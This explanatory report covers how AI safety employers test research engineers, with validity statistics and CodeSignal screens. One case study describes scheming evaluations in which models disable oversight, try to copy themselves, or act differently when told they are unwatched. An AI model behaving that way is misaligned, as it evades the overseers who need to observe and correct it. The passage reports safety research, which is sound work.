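# Coding and machine-learning engineering tests for AI safety research engineers

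## What safety research engineers do and how employers test them

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how people can detect or prevent it. Much of the work is experimental. A team might put a language model in an invented situation to see whether it will deceive its user, or train several versions of a model and compare how they behave. These teams work at AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, at nonprofits, and in government institutes. Research engineers build, run and debug a team's experiments, and often help design them.

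Employers usually test a candidate's programming before they hire. Some tests are short, timed puzzles about data structures and algorithms, which are common in the wider software industry. Others are closer to the job, such as a small machine-learning project to finish at home or a broken training script to repair. Safety teams have published very little evidence on whether tests closer to the job pick better research engineers, though it seems plausible that they would. Most public information comes from employers' descriptions of their own hiring process and candidates' recollections of being tested.

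### A small experiment, from question to result

*Scheming evals mislead in both directions* is an unusually frank account of the daily work, posted on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish informal results. A team spent several weeks testing language models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a misaligned goal while appearing to comply. Apollo Research, a safety organisation with offices in London and San Francisco, had already shown that models will sometimes disable oversight or try to copy themselves elsewhere when they have a goal and meet an obstacle to it. The team followed up by asking whether a model would act differently when told it was being evaluated than when told it was in real use.

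To measure this, they first compared each model's actions under the two descriptions and gave the model a score, which was positive if it held back from a forbidden action when "watched" and took it when "unwatched". Designing a measure takes research judgement, and it can go wrong before anyone writes code. For *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) publicly registered a plan to test six models for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, then realised that the chosen questions measured factual recall instead and had to add a different set.

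The scheming team then wrote the code, starting from a community re-implementation of Apollo's test harness, the program that sets up each trial and records it. For every trial, the harness started the model in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), wrote a memo about whether this was an evaluation or production, gave the model a task and let it issue commands for up to 20 turns. A scorer then checked the record for violations. Most of this is ordinary software engineering: reading someone else's code, handling files and isolated environments, and writing Python that other people can maintain. At this stage of a training experiment, the engineer would write a data pipeline and a training loop, and would also need to know a machine-learning library such as PyTorch.

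Running the trials also takes ordinary engineering skills, chiefly keeping many jobs running at once and noticing when some fail. Engineers can retry a failed job in a web service, but trials missing from an experiment shrink the sample and may differ from the ones that finished. In a later part of the project, the team dropped trials that ran out of time, which left the model DeepSeek-R1 with only 11 to 20 trials in three of four conditions, and with wide error margins.

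OpenAI's o1 model scored +0.40 when given a goal tied to its own survival, by far the strongest sign of scheming in the project. The team nearly reran the condition to confirm the result, which would have sent the new trials through the same scorer. Instead, they read the transcripts by hand.

This step probably has the least in common with ordinary software work. An experimenter, unlike a developer fixing a checkout page, does not know the right answer in advance, so a fault and a discovery can look the same. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes more cases, taken from two public rankings of AI agents. In one, a grader had not run, and in another, a cost had been counted twice, but the output looked normal each time. The paper does not survey how common such errors are. A bug may also make an agent look weaker than it is by stopping it from solving a task,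 according to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models. Partly for this reason, UK AISI increasingly analyses transcripts as well as reporting pass rates.

The +0.40 came from a scoring error. In one family of scenarios, the output file, ranking.json, initially contained only an empty list. On the model's first turn, when it had only read something, the scorer opened this file, found none of the required items and logged a covert violation. One violation marked the whole trial, whatever the model did afterwards. Of the 712 affected trials, 676 were false positives. When the team recomputed the score, o1's +0.40 fell to 0.00. Tracing a bad output to the responsible line is ordinary debugging, which any good programmer does, but here the team worked from transcripts rather than an error message.

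The project had another fault, although the scorer worked as designed. In one condition, the team told models that a harmful AI system was about to go into use alongside them. The scorer counted only secret sabotage, so it recorded a reaction from Claude Opus 4.6 in only 12% of trials. In the other 88%, the model had objected openly in its written report. To find the fault, someone had to ask what the score was supposed to measure. The team then built a classifier that separated covert responses, open responses and silence, and checked it against 35 transcripts that one person had labelled by hand. The classifier showed that Minimax, a model the team had been about to drop as unresponsive, responded in 80% to 90% of trials, nearly always openly.

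Analysis has traps of its own, and here the useful skill is statistics. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do autonomously, publishes a "time horizon" for each model: the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Its analysts fit a curve to each model's successes and failures,

p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where p is the chance of success, t the time a human needs for the task, h the time horizon, β the steepness of the curve, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, the fitting code also contained a penalty on β². The penalty pulled β towards zero and so flattened every curve slightly. For the strongest models, that pushed the 50% point out to longer tasks. Removing it in March 2026 cut recent models' horizons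 by up to 20%. A penalty like this is a routine device in statistical software, and a code reviewer with no statistics would have had little reason to question it.

The scoring rule can matter even more. If Gringras had detected refusals by keyword instead of using a language model as judge, four of five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or overstated.

Reporting comes last. The scheming team repaired the scorer, rewrote the affected reports and retracted the finding. Software engineers also write up their failures, but a research engineer's report is often the product itself. The team advised reading ten transcripts before starting a large run, which they believe would have caught both of their worst errors.

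### The role and experimental productivity

Employers differ on where a research engineer's job ends and a research scientist's begins. In *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, UK AISI's 2026 advert for its Model Transparency team, scientists design experiments and engineers build the tools and infrastructure that make research fast, but the institute invites candidates anywhere between the two. In *Research Engineer*, a UK AISI advert from the same season for a team that studies AI's effects on society, engineers help to "design, implement and run experiments". METR (2026) has merged its applications for research engineers, research scientists and research leads into a single opening.

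These employers want engineering skills close to those the scheming experiment demanded. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* describes the daily work as connecting new models to the organisation's test software, running them on tasks, checking the results carefully and explaining them to audiences that include regulators. It lists strong software engineering (including debugging from logs), speed, and enough attention to detail to spot bugs in transcripts as requirements, and research taste only as a "nice to have". Apollo also wants speed. *Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals*, a post from late 2025, describes an engineer who runs a campaign of evaluations every couple of weeks. The Model Transparency advert also calls for every candidate to be able to supervise AI agents and verify the quality of their work.

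Such adverts describe what this report calls experimental productivity, meaning how quickly and reliably a person turns research questions into correct, usable experimental results. Speed alone is a poor guide to it, because an engineer who had reported the +0.40 at once would have finished sooner with a false result. The adverts are evidence of what employers say they want, but they contain no data on whether people with these skills go on to produce better experiments.

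### The tests

A general software interview is a coding assessment designed for ordinary software jobs, with no machine-learning content. It bears most directly on the building and debugging in the experiment above, and hardly at all on the suspicion that a striking number is false. Employers choose from several formats, some of which they can fill with either general or machine-learning problems:

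- An algorithm interview is a live or timed test on short problems about data structures and algorithms.
- A coding screen is a standardised, automatically scored programming test, used early to reduce the number of applicants.
- A take-home task is a bounded assignment that the candidate does alone, in their own working environment, and that the employer grades afterwards.
- In a debugging exercise the candidate finds and repairs faults in code that someone else wrote.
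- In a pair-programming interview the candidate and the interviewer work on code together.

Four organisations publish enough about their hiring to show when such tests take place. The stages below come from METR's *Careers*, Apollo Research's *Careers at Apollo*, UK AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* and Epoch AI's *Our Hiring Process*. Epoch is a research institute that mainly tracks AI progress rather than working on safety, but the stages given for it are for its *Engineering Lead, Benchmarking* role, which is close to evaluation work.

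| Employer | Coding and technical tests | Other stages | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Code screen; one or more take-home work tests; technical interviews or assessments | Behavioural interviews; in-person work trial, typically about 2 days | December 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Take-home task, 2–2.5 hours; typically three role-specific interviews, 60 minutes each | Application review; screening call, 30 minutes; interview with leadership, 60 minutes | October 2026 |
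| UK AISI | One or two skills assessments, such as technical interviews and take-home coding tests | CV and short statement; two to four interviews, including one with leadership | November 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Coding interview; technical interview; paid take-home task, 5–10 hours | Application review; interview with the manager, about 60 minutes | June 2025 |

These are employers' own descriptions, and actual practice may vary by role. METR says candidates usually go through a combination or subset of its stages. UK AISI gives no durations and adjusts the process to the role and the candidate. The Epoch entry is the oldest, and Epoch AI's careers page as of November 2026, *Join us in understanding the path of AI*, lists vacancies but no general hiring stages. A more general version of Epoch AI's *Our Hiring Process*, from July 2025, replaces the coding interview with a first skills task that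 takes from 20 minutes to a few hours, depending on the role.

All four use take-home work, but the time required varies widely. Apollo's full process takes about six and a half or seven hours, and Epoch's take-home task alone can take longer. Epoch pays for that task and grades it anonymously. METR pays for its work tests and for its work trial, in which the candidate works at the organisation for a short period before any offer. The trial seems to have become shorter. In a general-interest notice first posted in January 2023 and still listed in 2026, METR proposes a trial of one to four weeks.

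None of the four mentions a debugging exercise or pair programming by name. Either could be part of a "technical interview", so the published stages do not show how common these formats are. None lists reference checks as a stage either.

Employers tend to give coding tests before interviews with the most senior staff. UK AISI's Model Transparency team, for example, lists its technical assessment third, after a screening call and before a research interview, a behavioural interview and a final conversation with senior leaders. In a research interview, the candidate might outline an evaluation that could detect a deceptive model, or defend the choices in a past project.

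Other employers may use a different sequence. Yong and Joseph, writing on LessWrong in 2026, say that AI safety interviews are less standardised than ordinary software interviews and often differ between teams in one organisation. Some employers devote only a round or two to safety, while others devote the entire process to it. Most processes for dedicated safety teams still include standard technical assessments, they write. Yong is a machine-learning researcher and Joseph manages research programmes at Constellation, a nonprofit that runs safety fellowships, so this is an informed impression and not a count. They advise candidates to prepare as they would for any research scientist or machine-learning engineer role, and their example is machine-learning fundamentals such as optimisation and training dynamics. "Standard" therefore includes rounds that are ordinary in the machine-learning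 industry but not part of a general software interview.

In its advert *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, Apollo goes further and rules out general coding interviews in the style of LeetCode, a website of practice problems for algorithm interviews. It says its technical interviews will stay close to tasks from the job, and suggests that candidates prepare by building evaluations of language-model agents in Inspect, an open-source tool for running such tests.

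## What it means for a test to predict job performance

Apollo's rule keeps its interviews close to the content of the job, but a test that resembles a job can still predict poorly who will do it well. Personnel psychologists check how well a test predicts performance by comparing people's scores with a later measure of their work, called the criterion. This might be a supervisor's rating after a year or a count of what the employee produced. A test's predictive validity is the correlation between its scores and the criterion, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

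### What a correlation buys

A validity of 0.30 sounds weak, since the scores then account for only 9% of the variation in performance. It can still be worth a lot to an employer with many applicants. Suppose that test scores and performance both follow a bell curve, and measure each in standard deviations above the applicant average. Then

expected performance of hires = validity × average test score of hires.

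If an employer hires the top 10% on the test, its hires score about 1.75 standard deviations above the average applicant. If the test's validity is 0.30, their expected job performance is about 0.53 standard deviations above the applicant average. Hiring the top half would put it only 0.24 standard deviations above.

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, converted such gains into output by multiplying them by the standard deviation of workers' output, expressed as a percentage of the average worker's output. They estimated this at 48% for managerial and professional jobs, using studies that counted what employees produced. A gain of 0.53 standard deviations would then mean about 25% more output per hire than choosing at random. Because the 48% is an average over many occupations, it gives only a rough idea of the gain to expect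 for research engineers.

An employer using the same test would misjudge many individuals. Assuming a bell curve, about three in ten of the people hired from the top 10% of scorers would perform below the average applicant. The employer would also turn away nearly four in five of the applicants who would have performed in the top tenth.

When a dataset records only whether each applicant was selected, analysts often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen selected applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. Suppose two selected applicants scored 80 and 60, and three rejected applicants scored 70, 50 and 40. The selected applicant has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5. A high AUC shows that the scores tend to match the selection decisions, which may have been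 made by people who had seen the scores. Because the dataset doesn't record job performance, the AUC can't show whether the selected applicants went on to do better work.

Reliability is how consistent a score would be with a different grader, task or day. Noise in either the test or the measure of job performance tends to lower the observed correlation between them. The highest correlation one can expect to observe is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a take-home task and a supervisor's rating each have a reliability of 0.60, that maximum is 0.60, even when both depend on exactly the same skill.

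Psychologists usually correct for noise in the criterion by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the criterion's reliability. They don't correct for noise in the test, because an employer has to hire on the scores it has. The correction depends on how well two supervisors agree about the same employee. The usual estimates of that reliability are 0.52, which raises every observed correlation by 39%, and 0.60, which raises it by 29%.

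### Range restriction

An employer normally sees job performance only for the people it hired. If it hired them for their test scores, they all scored well, and the differences left among them are small. The correlation between score and performance within this group will then be lower than it would be across all applicants. This distortion is called range restriction, and when the employer selected on the test itself, the standard correction is

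corrected r = r·u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)),

where r is the correlation among the hires and u is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of hires' scores. Take r = 0.30 and u = 1.5. The top of the fraction is 0.45. The bottom is √(1 + 0.09 × 1.25), or about 1.05, and the corrected validity is about 0.43.

An employer that hired nearly two-thirds of its applicants strictly by score would get a u of 1.5. Hiring only the top 10% would give a u of about 2.4, and a test with a true validity of 0.30 would then show a correlation of only about 0.13 among the hires. A safety team that compared its twenty engineers' test scores with their later work could easily conclude that a useful test was worthless.

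Few employers hire on one score, though. They also use CVs, interviews and their own impressions. When an employer selects people on some other measure, the spread of test scores shrinks only to the extent that the test correlates with that measure. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much it shrinks. Hiring the top half of applicants on the test itself cuts the standard deviation of scores to 0.60 of its value among all applicants. Hiring the top 30% on a measure that correlates 0.5 with the test cuts it only to 0.90. Correcting for the reduced spread hardly matters in the second case, and much of the argument over which hiring tests work best has depended on this difference.

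### What the meta-analyses found

A single hiring study is usually too small to show reliably how well a test predicts job performance. Schmidt and Hunter put the typical size at 40 to 70 employees, few enough that chance alone can make the same test look good in one company and bad in another. They therefore used meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, to summarise 85 years of research on 19 hiring methods. The studies usually measured job performance by a supervisor's rating.

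Four of their methods are relevant to engineering tests. In a work sample, the candidate does part of the job, as in a debugging exercise or a realistic take-home task. A job-knowledge test measures what the candidate knows about the work, much like an interview on machine-learning fundamentals. In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same job-related questions and score the answers against a common standard. A cognitive test measures general reasoning. In the 1998 results, work samples predicted job performance best, and the other three did nearly as well.

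Sackett and colleagues accepted the formula for range restriction but objected that earlier meta-analysts had often taken u from predictive studies and applied it to all studies. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and later see how they perform, while in a concurrent study they test current employees, whom the employer chose on other grounds. Normally only predictive studies supply the applicants' standard deviation, which is needed to calculate u, but about 80% of validity studies are concurrent.

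Much of the 1998 figure of 0.51 for cognitive tests came from these corrections. The average observed correlation was 0.28. Correcting for noisy ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction, with a u of 1.5, raised it to 0.51. The original analyst had no applicant data and used pooled data on employees from many different jobs instead. A later batch of 264 studies from the same American testing programme gave a u of only 1.06. Sackett and colleagues dropped the range restriction correction, added newer and European data, and arrived at 0.31.

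The correlation for structured interviews had similarly been corrected from an observed 0.28 to 0.51, using values of u from just 14 of 245 studies. The revision lowered this estimate less, because a later meta-analysis had found higher observed correlations.

The table compares the 1998 estimates with those of 2022. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also stressed how much validity varies between settings. The last column gives the level that validity would fall below in about one setting in ten.

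| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

The estimate for work samples fell furthest, from 0.54 to 0.33, but for a different reason. The old figure had never been corrected for range restriction, and Sackett and colleagues replaced it with the result of a newer meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005). The newer study compared work samples with supervisors' ratings and objective measures of performance, using 54 studies, 53 of them concurrent. The average observed correlation was 0.26, or 0.33 after correction for noise in the performance measures.

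These figures give only modest support to the idea that a test should resemble the job. In the 2022 estimates, the correlation with job performance is only 0.02 higher for work samples than for cognitive tests, and both correlations vary between settings by far more than that. Studies of job-knowledge tests give stronger support. The average observed correlation was 0.31 in the 59 studies where the test covered knowledge specific to the job, and 0.22 across all 164 studies, including those with tests irrelevant to the job. This is probably the closest the general literature comes to comparing a machine-learning test with a general software test. It may exaggerate the benefit of a job-specific test, because some of the irrelevant tests were extreme mismatches, such as a mechanical-aptitude test for stenographers, whereas a general coding test covers a good part of a research engineer's job.

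These meta-analyses have no separate category for algorithm interviews. Such an interview could count as a work sample of programming or as a reasoning test in a programming language, and its expected validity would differ slightly between the two. How an employer runs the interview may matter more. Structured interviews have about twice the average validity of unstructured ones, so a safety team might gain as much from asking every candidate the same questions and agreeing in advance how to score the answers as from changing the subject of the test. Employers can also combine methods. Sackett and colleagues found that the revision lowered the average validity of combinations of up to five common methods only from 0.51 to 0.47.

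### Replies and newer estimates

In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) objected that range restriction can be substantial in concurrent studies too. Sackett and colleagues agreed that it can be if the employer hired at most a tenth of applicants using a measure that correlates above about 0.70 with the new test, but they thought it implausible that the old studies met these conditions on average. Other critics pointed to older meta-analyses in which predictive and concurrent studies gave similar correlations, which would be surprising if one design suffered much more restriction than the other. They also argued that a lack of data on range restriction is no reason to assume there was none. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes (2023) defended cognitive tests in particular, citing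 evidence from several kinds of criteria.

If the critics are right, the 2022 figures are somewhat too low. Sackett and colleagues acknowledge that risk and prefer a small underestimate to a large overestimate. But their exception could easily apply to a safety team. Suppose a team hires one applicant in twenty, mostly on coding tests, and then tries out a new coding test on its own staff. Because the team is so selective and the old and new tests overlap heavily, the correlation between staff scores and job performance could badly understate the new test's value for choosing among applicants.

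Newer data have lowered the estimate for cognitive tests again. An early version of one analysis pooled 113 studies from the 21st century and found an average observed correlation of 0.16, or 0.23 after corrections. The published version, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), gives 0.22. A possible explanation, suggested in the early version, is that manufacturing jobs, which dominated the older data, had given way to work in which cooperation counts for more.

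Steel and Fariborzi (2024) offer another explanation in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*. They analysed 649 validity coefficients from four periods and found that validity fell steeply, both before and after correction for range restriction. They attribute the fall to more employers requiring degrees, which makes the applicants for a given job more alike in general ability and so harder to distinguish with a test of that ability. In about 75% of their cases, correcting for range restriction now makes little difference. The same may well happen in safety hiring, where many applicants already have technical degrees or programming jobs. A general reasoning test, or a coding puzzle that works like one, would then do little to distinguish between them.

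### Studies of programmers

The evidence on programmers is much thinner. Employers have long used aptitude tests to hire them, and a few researchers have compared the scores with job performance. *Predictive Validation of a Computer Programmer Selection Test* (Duvall, 1981) gave the Aptitude Test for Programmer Personnel to 32 programmers at a tax-processing company and collected ratings from their immediate supervisors. The scores did not significantly predict the ratings.

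This is a measured outcome, but it is weak evidence. With 32 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation among such programmers had been 0.30, a study of this size would have failed to find a significant correlation about six times in ten. *Validation of a Selection Battery for Computer Programmers* (Tuseth, 1979) similarly compared supervisors' ratings with scores on the Computer Programmer Aptitude Battery and other tests, but for only 38 programmers at a food retailer. Studies this small can't show whether a test is useful, and any single safety team will face the same problem.

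Bergersen, Sjøberg and Dybå (2014) took more trouble over the test itself. They had 65 professional developers from eight countries solve 19 Java programming tasks over two days, and used the results to build a measure of programming skill with the Rasch model. In its simplest form, the model is

p = σ(θ − b),

where p is the chance that a person solves a task, θ the person's skill, b the task's difficulty, and σ the logistic function, as in METR's time-horizon curve. Skill and difficulty share one scale, which lets researchers compare people who attempted different tasks and notice tasks that don't fit with the rest.

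Their measure had satisfactory internal consistency and correlated with other variables as expected from theory. This is good evidence that it captures programming skill, and the team suggested using it in recruitment. Establishing predictive validity, however, would require following the developers and recording how well they did their jobs. The test also took two days, which is as long as METR's typical work trial and many times longer than a coding screen, so a short screen with two or three problems will probably measure the same skill much less reliably.

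In *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers*, Romaniuk (2026) examined whether interview questions are relevant to software work. He collected 945 distinct questions from public preparation material, including LeetCode, and scored each by how far the knowledge it tests is from ordinary engineering. About 80% tested knowledge that engineers use routinely or often, and under 8% fell in the two most distant categories. There is no sign that a second person checked the scores, and the collection doesn't show how often employers ask each question.

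Romaniuk also surveyed 911 people, recruited through Reddit and LinkedIn, about interviews in four periods since 2005. They recalled live interviews growing from about 1.3 hours in 2005–2010 to 5.5 hours in 2018–2022, then staying at that length. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the gap between interviews and real work at 2.0 for 2005–2010, 3.7 for 2018–2022 and 3.1 for 2023–2026. The respondents were volunteers, mostly engineers and candidates, answering from memory, and some may not have worked in every period they rated. The questionnaire also gave examples of mismatch for each period, which could have influenced the answers.

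The two results are compatible. A process can consist of sensible questions and still feel remote from the job, for instance because it covers far more than the role needs or forbids normal tools. Neither result shows who performs well after hiring, as Romaniuk acknowledges. A question about hash tables might be relevant to nearly every engineer's work, but it won't separate good engineers from average ones if nearly every candidate can answer it.

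### Choosing a criterion for research engineers

Even if a safety team followed its hires for several years, it would still have to decide what counts as good performance. Each of the obvious measures captures only part of experimental productivity.

Supervisors' ratings are the usual measure of job performance. A supervisor can consider things that counts leave out, such as whether an engineer's results hold up or whether colleagues can build on the code. But supervisors disagree with each other. Sackett and colleagues cite one estimate that puts the reliability of ratings at only 0.48 for highly complex jobs, which probably include research engineering. Many validity studies also don't record what the raters were judging, and one supervisor may reward speed while another rewards caution. Ratings can also miss errors nobody has found yet, such as the one behind the false +0.40 scheming score.

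Outsiders can check a count of an engineer's papers. However, whether a paper appears depends on the project, the other authors and the employer's willingness to publish, and it may appear long after the work is done. Good work can also lower the count. An engineer who discovers that a striking result comes from a scoring bug, for example, may leave the team with one paper fewer. On a team like METR's, a good year might produce several careful evaluations and no papers.

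Code volume is the easiest of the three measures to collect and probably the worst. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (Feitelson, 2015) cites a finding that professional programmers spend only about half their time coding. Some of a research engineer's most valuable work produces almost no code, such as reading ten transcripts before a large run or deleting a penalty term that biases the results. Volume is also a weaker measure of the engineer when AI agents write much of the code.

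The length of the observation matters too. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, which people reach when they know they are being watched for a short time, from typical performance over months. The US Army, for example, observed maximum performance by having soldiers carry out tasks such as repairing a broken radio while an observer filled in a checklist. A timed coding test is much closer to that than to ordinary work. It could identify people who can debug an experiment without showing whether they check their results when nobody is watching.

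A measure closer to actual job performance would come from tracking each engineer's experiments over a long period, with a second researcher rechecking a sample of the results and at least two people rating the work independently. The period would have to be long because output varies. Even for supermarket cashiers, whose work hardly changes from week to week, the number of items scanned per minute had a reliability of 0.80 over one week and 0.95 over four. An engineer might spend one month building a test harness and the next running forty experiments on it, so measuring their output reliably would take much longer than four weeks.

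## Algorithm interviews and standardised coding screens

Algorithm interviews and staged coding screens test different skills, though people often lump them together as general software interviews. In a staged screen, candidates write a small program and then extend it to meet a series of new requirements. Some common complaints about algorithm interviews don't apply to staged screens.

### A puzzle with a known technique

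Two Sum is a puzzle in which the candidate gets a list of numbers and a target, and must find the positions of two numbers that add up to the target. *How do Software Engineering Candidates Prepare for Technical Interviews?* (Bell, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) uses it as its example of this kind of question. LeetCode rates it "easy", and its users report being asked it in interviews at Google, Meta and Amazon.

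The obvious way to find two numbers in the list 8, 3, 11, 5 that add up to 16 is to try every pair. That works for four numbers, but a list of 10,000 contains about 50 million pairs. A faster program uses a hash table, a structure that finds a stored item in about the same time however many items it holds. The program goes through the list once, checking whether the table contains the partner that would complete the sum and then adding the current number to the table. At 8 it looks for 8, at 3 for 13 and at 11 for 5, and finds none of them. At 5 it looks for 11, which is in the table, so the answer is the third and fourth positions. The longer list now needs at most 10,000 lookups. Interviewers expect candidates to describe this as reducing the running time from O(n²) to O(n), where n is the length of the list.

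In the traditional format, the candidate writes the solution on a whiteboard or in a plain text editor and explains each step to an interviewer. The interviewer's presence can lower performance. Because the whole problem depends on one idea, a candidate who knows it may finish in minutes and others may never solve it. One of Bell and colleagues' respondents complained that some puzzles call for algorithms that took brilliant people years to invent.

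In Glassdoor's *Research Engineer Interview* (2026), an anonymous candidate for a research engineer role at Google DeepMind's London office reported being given two standard data-structure and algorithm problems in April 2026. The candidate didn't mention a safety team.

### A program that must absorb new requirements

A staged screen begins with something that almost any programmer can write. Suppose the task is an in-memory database, a program that stores values under names (keys) without saving them to disk. The requirements arrive in four levels:

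1. Store a value under a key and read it back.
2. List every key that begins with a given prefix.
3. Let each entry have a lifetime, after which it disappears.
4. Back up the database at one moment and restore it at another, so that each entry keeps the lifetime it had left.

One candidate puts the bare values in a Python dictionary, which is a hash table, and lets every function read the dictionary directly. This is the quickest way through the first two levels. At level 3, this design has nowhere to put an expiry time, so the candidate adds a second dictionary for expiry times and changes every function to check both. This makes it easy to introduce a bug. For example, a user might store "cat" at time 10 with a lifetime of 5, then overwrite it at time 12 with no lifetime. If the code fails to clear the old expiry time, the new entry, which should be permanent, disappears at time 15.

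Another candidate spends a few more minutes on level 1. They store a small record under each key and make every function read it through a single helper. At level 3 they add an expiry time to the record and one check to the helper, so reading and searching both respect lifetimes. Overwriting an entry replaces the whole record, including its expiry time, so the "cat" bug can't occur.

Level 4 widens the gap between the two candidates. An entry that expires at time 15 has 3 units left when the user makes a backup at time 12. If the user restores it at time 100, it should last until 103. If the backup stored the expiry time of 15 instead, the entry would already have expired when restored. The task takes no unusual algorithm, but the second candidate needs only one loop to convert the records, while the first must convert two dictionaries and keep them consistent, probably with little time left.

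### CodeSignal's assessment

The best-documented test of this kind comes from CodeSignal, which sells coding assessments to employers. Its *Industry Coding Skills Evaluation Framework* (2021) describes a single project with four levels, all to be completed within 90 minutes.

| Level | What the candidate adds | Expected time | Total lines of code so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3–4 simple methods | 10–15 minutes | 15–20 |
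| 2 | 1–2 methods that process data | 20–30 minutes | 30–45 |
| 3 | 3–5 methods, some extending earlier ones | 30–60 minutes | 90–130 |
| 4 | 1–2 methods that must work with everything before | 30–60 minutes | 110–160 |

The expected times add up to between 90 and 165 minutes, so only someone at the fast end of every range would finish. CodeSignal doesn't expect every candidate to finish, and how far they get is a large part of the measurement. Its sample project is a simplified file-hosting service, structured much like the database above. Candidates write code to upload and copy files, find the ten largest with a given prefix, make files expire, and then roll the whole service back to an earlier time. According to the framework, an inefficient early design has a moderate effect at level 3 and makes level 4 almost impossible within the time limit.

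CodeSignal's *What are the Industry Coding Assessment (ICA) rules* gives a score range of 200 to 600, with 200 reserved for people who submit nothing. Candidates may take the test twice in any 180 days, if an employer invites them again. CodeSignal's certified tests group questions into modules with roughly equal base points, which candidates earn as they solve more of each module. Completing a module also earns a bonus, which is larger for modules that are harder and better at separating strong candidates from weak ones. Employers also see a label for each skill, from "Developing" to "Expert", but CodeSignal says it hasn't validated these labels for hiring decisions.

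CodeSignal's *Industry Coding Framework*, a sales brochure, calls the test's overall score "predictive". Its main supporting figure comes from a customer that made offers to a 45% larger share of its on-site candidates after it replaced its technical phone screen with the test. At best, this means that later interviewers liked a larger share of the people who had passed, but it doesn't show that the new hires did better work.

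### The screen at Anthropic

Anthropic says in *Shape how AI meets the world* that its technical interviews use live coding tools such as CodeSignal and that candidates may look things up. In a 2025 advert for its AI safety fellowship, in which people spend two to six months on a research project, Anthropic describes a 90-minute Python screen that involves refactoring (reorganising existing code) and adapting to new requirements. Those who pass then have a 55-minute coding interview. Neither test involves machine learning. Anthropic calls most automated screens "pretty bad" but this one "unusually good", and says that for some teams it gives as much information as an interview, but the advert includes no data to support this. MATS, a training fellowship for safety researchers, used CodeSignal's industry assessment for its seventh to ninth cohorts, so scores can be compared with later research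 performance.

The other details come from candidates, mostly anonymous and mostly rejected. In Glassdoor's *Software Engineer Interview* (2023), one applicant describes a four-level project and warns others to expect to run out of time. Glassdoor's *AI Safety Fellow Interview* (2025) contains similar accounts. One applicant had to design a file system in four parts. Another had to pass every test before moving to the next level, and was rejected despite scoring above what they believed was the threshold. In *AI Safety Fellow Interview Experience*, on the interview-preparation site Exponent, a fellowship candidate recalls database-style CodeSignal rounds and no classic algorithm round.

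Applicants give conflicting accounts of what the screen rewards. One fellowship applicant says Anthropic told them by email that only completion, correctness and speed mattered, not clean code. An applicant for a researcher role, also on Glassdoor, describes the task as writing maintainable code. Both could be right, since a tidy design may earn no points itself but make the later levels faster to complete.

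The format may also have changed. Teki, an interview coach, reports in *Anthropic's CodeSignal Assessment in 2026* that three clients had six levels instead of four, but a software engineering candidate who posted on Glassdoor in May 2026 still described four. Three clients of one coach are weak evidence of a change, though Anthropic could be using both versions.

FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, also tests research engineer applicants on programming early, with a 72-minute assessment before two interviews and a paid work trial.

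### What a score captures

Both tests measure how quickly and fluently someone turns a clear idea into working code. The staged screen also measures whether they organise a program so that it is easy to extend, though only over an hour and a half. Research engineers need this skill because a test harness that starts with one model and one scenario soon has to handle six models, retries and a new scoring rule. A poor early design slows down every later experiment.

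CodeSignal's framework deliberately leaves out much of a research engineer's job. Its level descriptions exclude third-party libraries, which rules out PyTorch. They also exclude concurrency and distributed computing, although keeping many jobs running at once is a large part of running an experiment.

The lack of uncertainty in coding screens probably matters more. A database returns the same answer every time, so one failed test means there is a bug. When a language model behaves differently in two conditions, the difference may be chance, and the engineer has to decide how many trials are needed to tell. The database's tests also finish almost at once, whereas a training run can take days, so it is worth checking the set-up before starting. Passing the tests is success by definition in a coding screen, but in the scheming experiment the scorer ran without errors and produced a result of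 +0.40 that was entirely false.

An engineer quoted in interviewing.io's *Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions* (2026) found the screen's specification ambiguous and had to work out what it meant by running code repeatedly and seeing which hidden tests failed. The engineer guessed that people who pass are good at testing theories against a black box. This kind of experiment is a little closer to research than the rest of the screen, but the candidate can safely assume that the grader is right.

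### The effect of practice

The 131 candidates in Bell and colleagues' survey, nearly all of them users of two interview-practice sites, spent an average of 6.5 hours a week preparing for these tests, with a median of 4. Those who practised with other people or practised explaining their work aloud felt better prepared, but those who studied longer or solved more LeetCode problems a day did not. The survey didn't measure how they performed.

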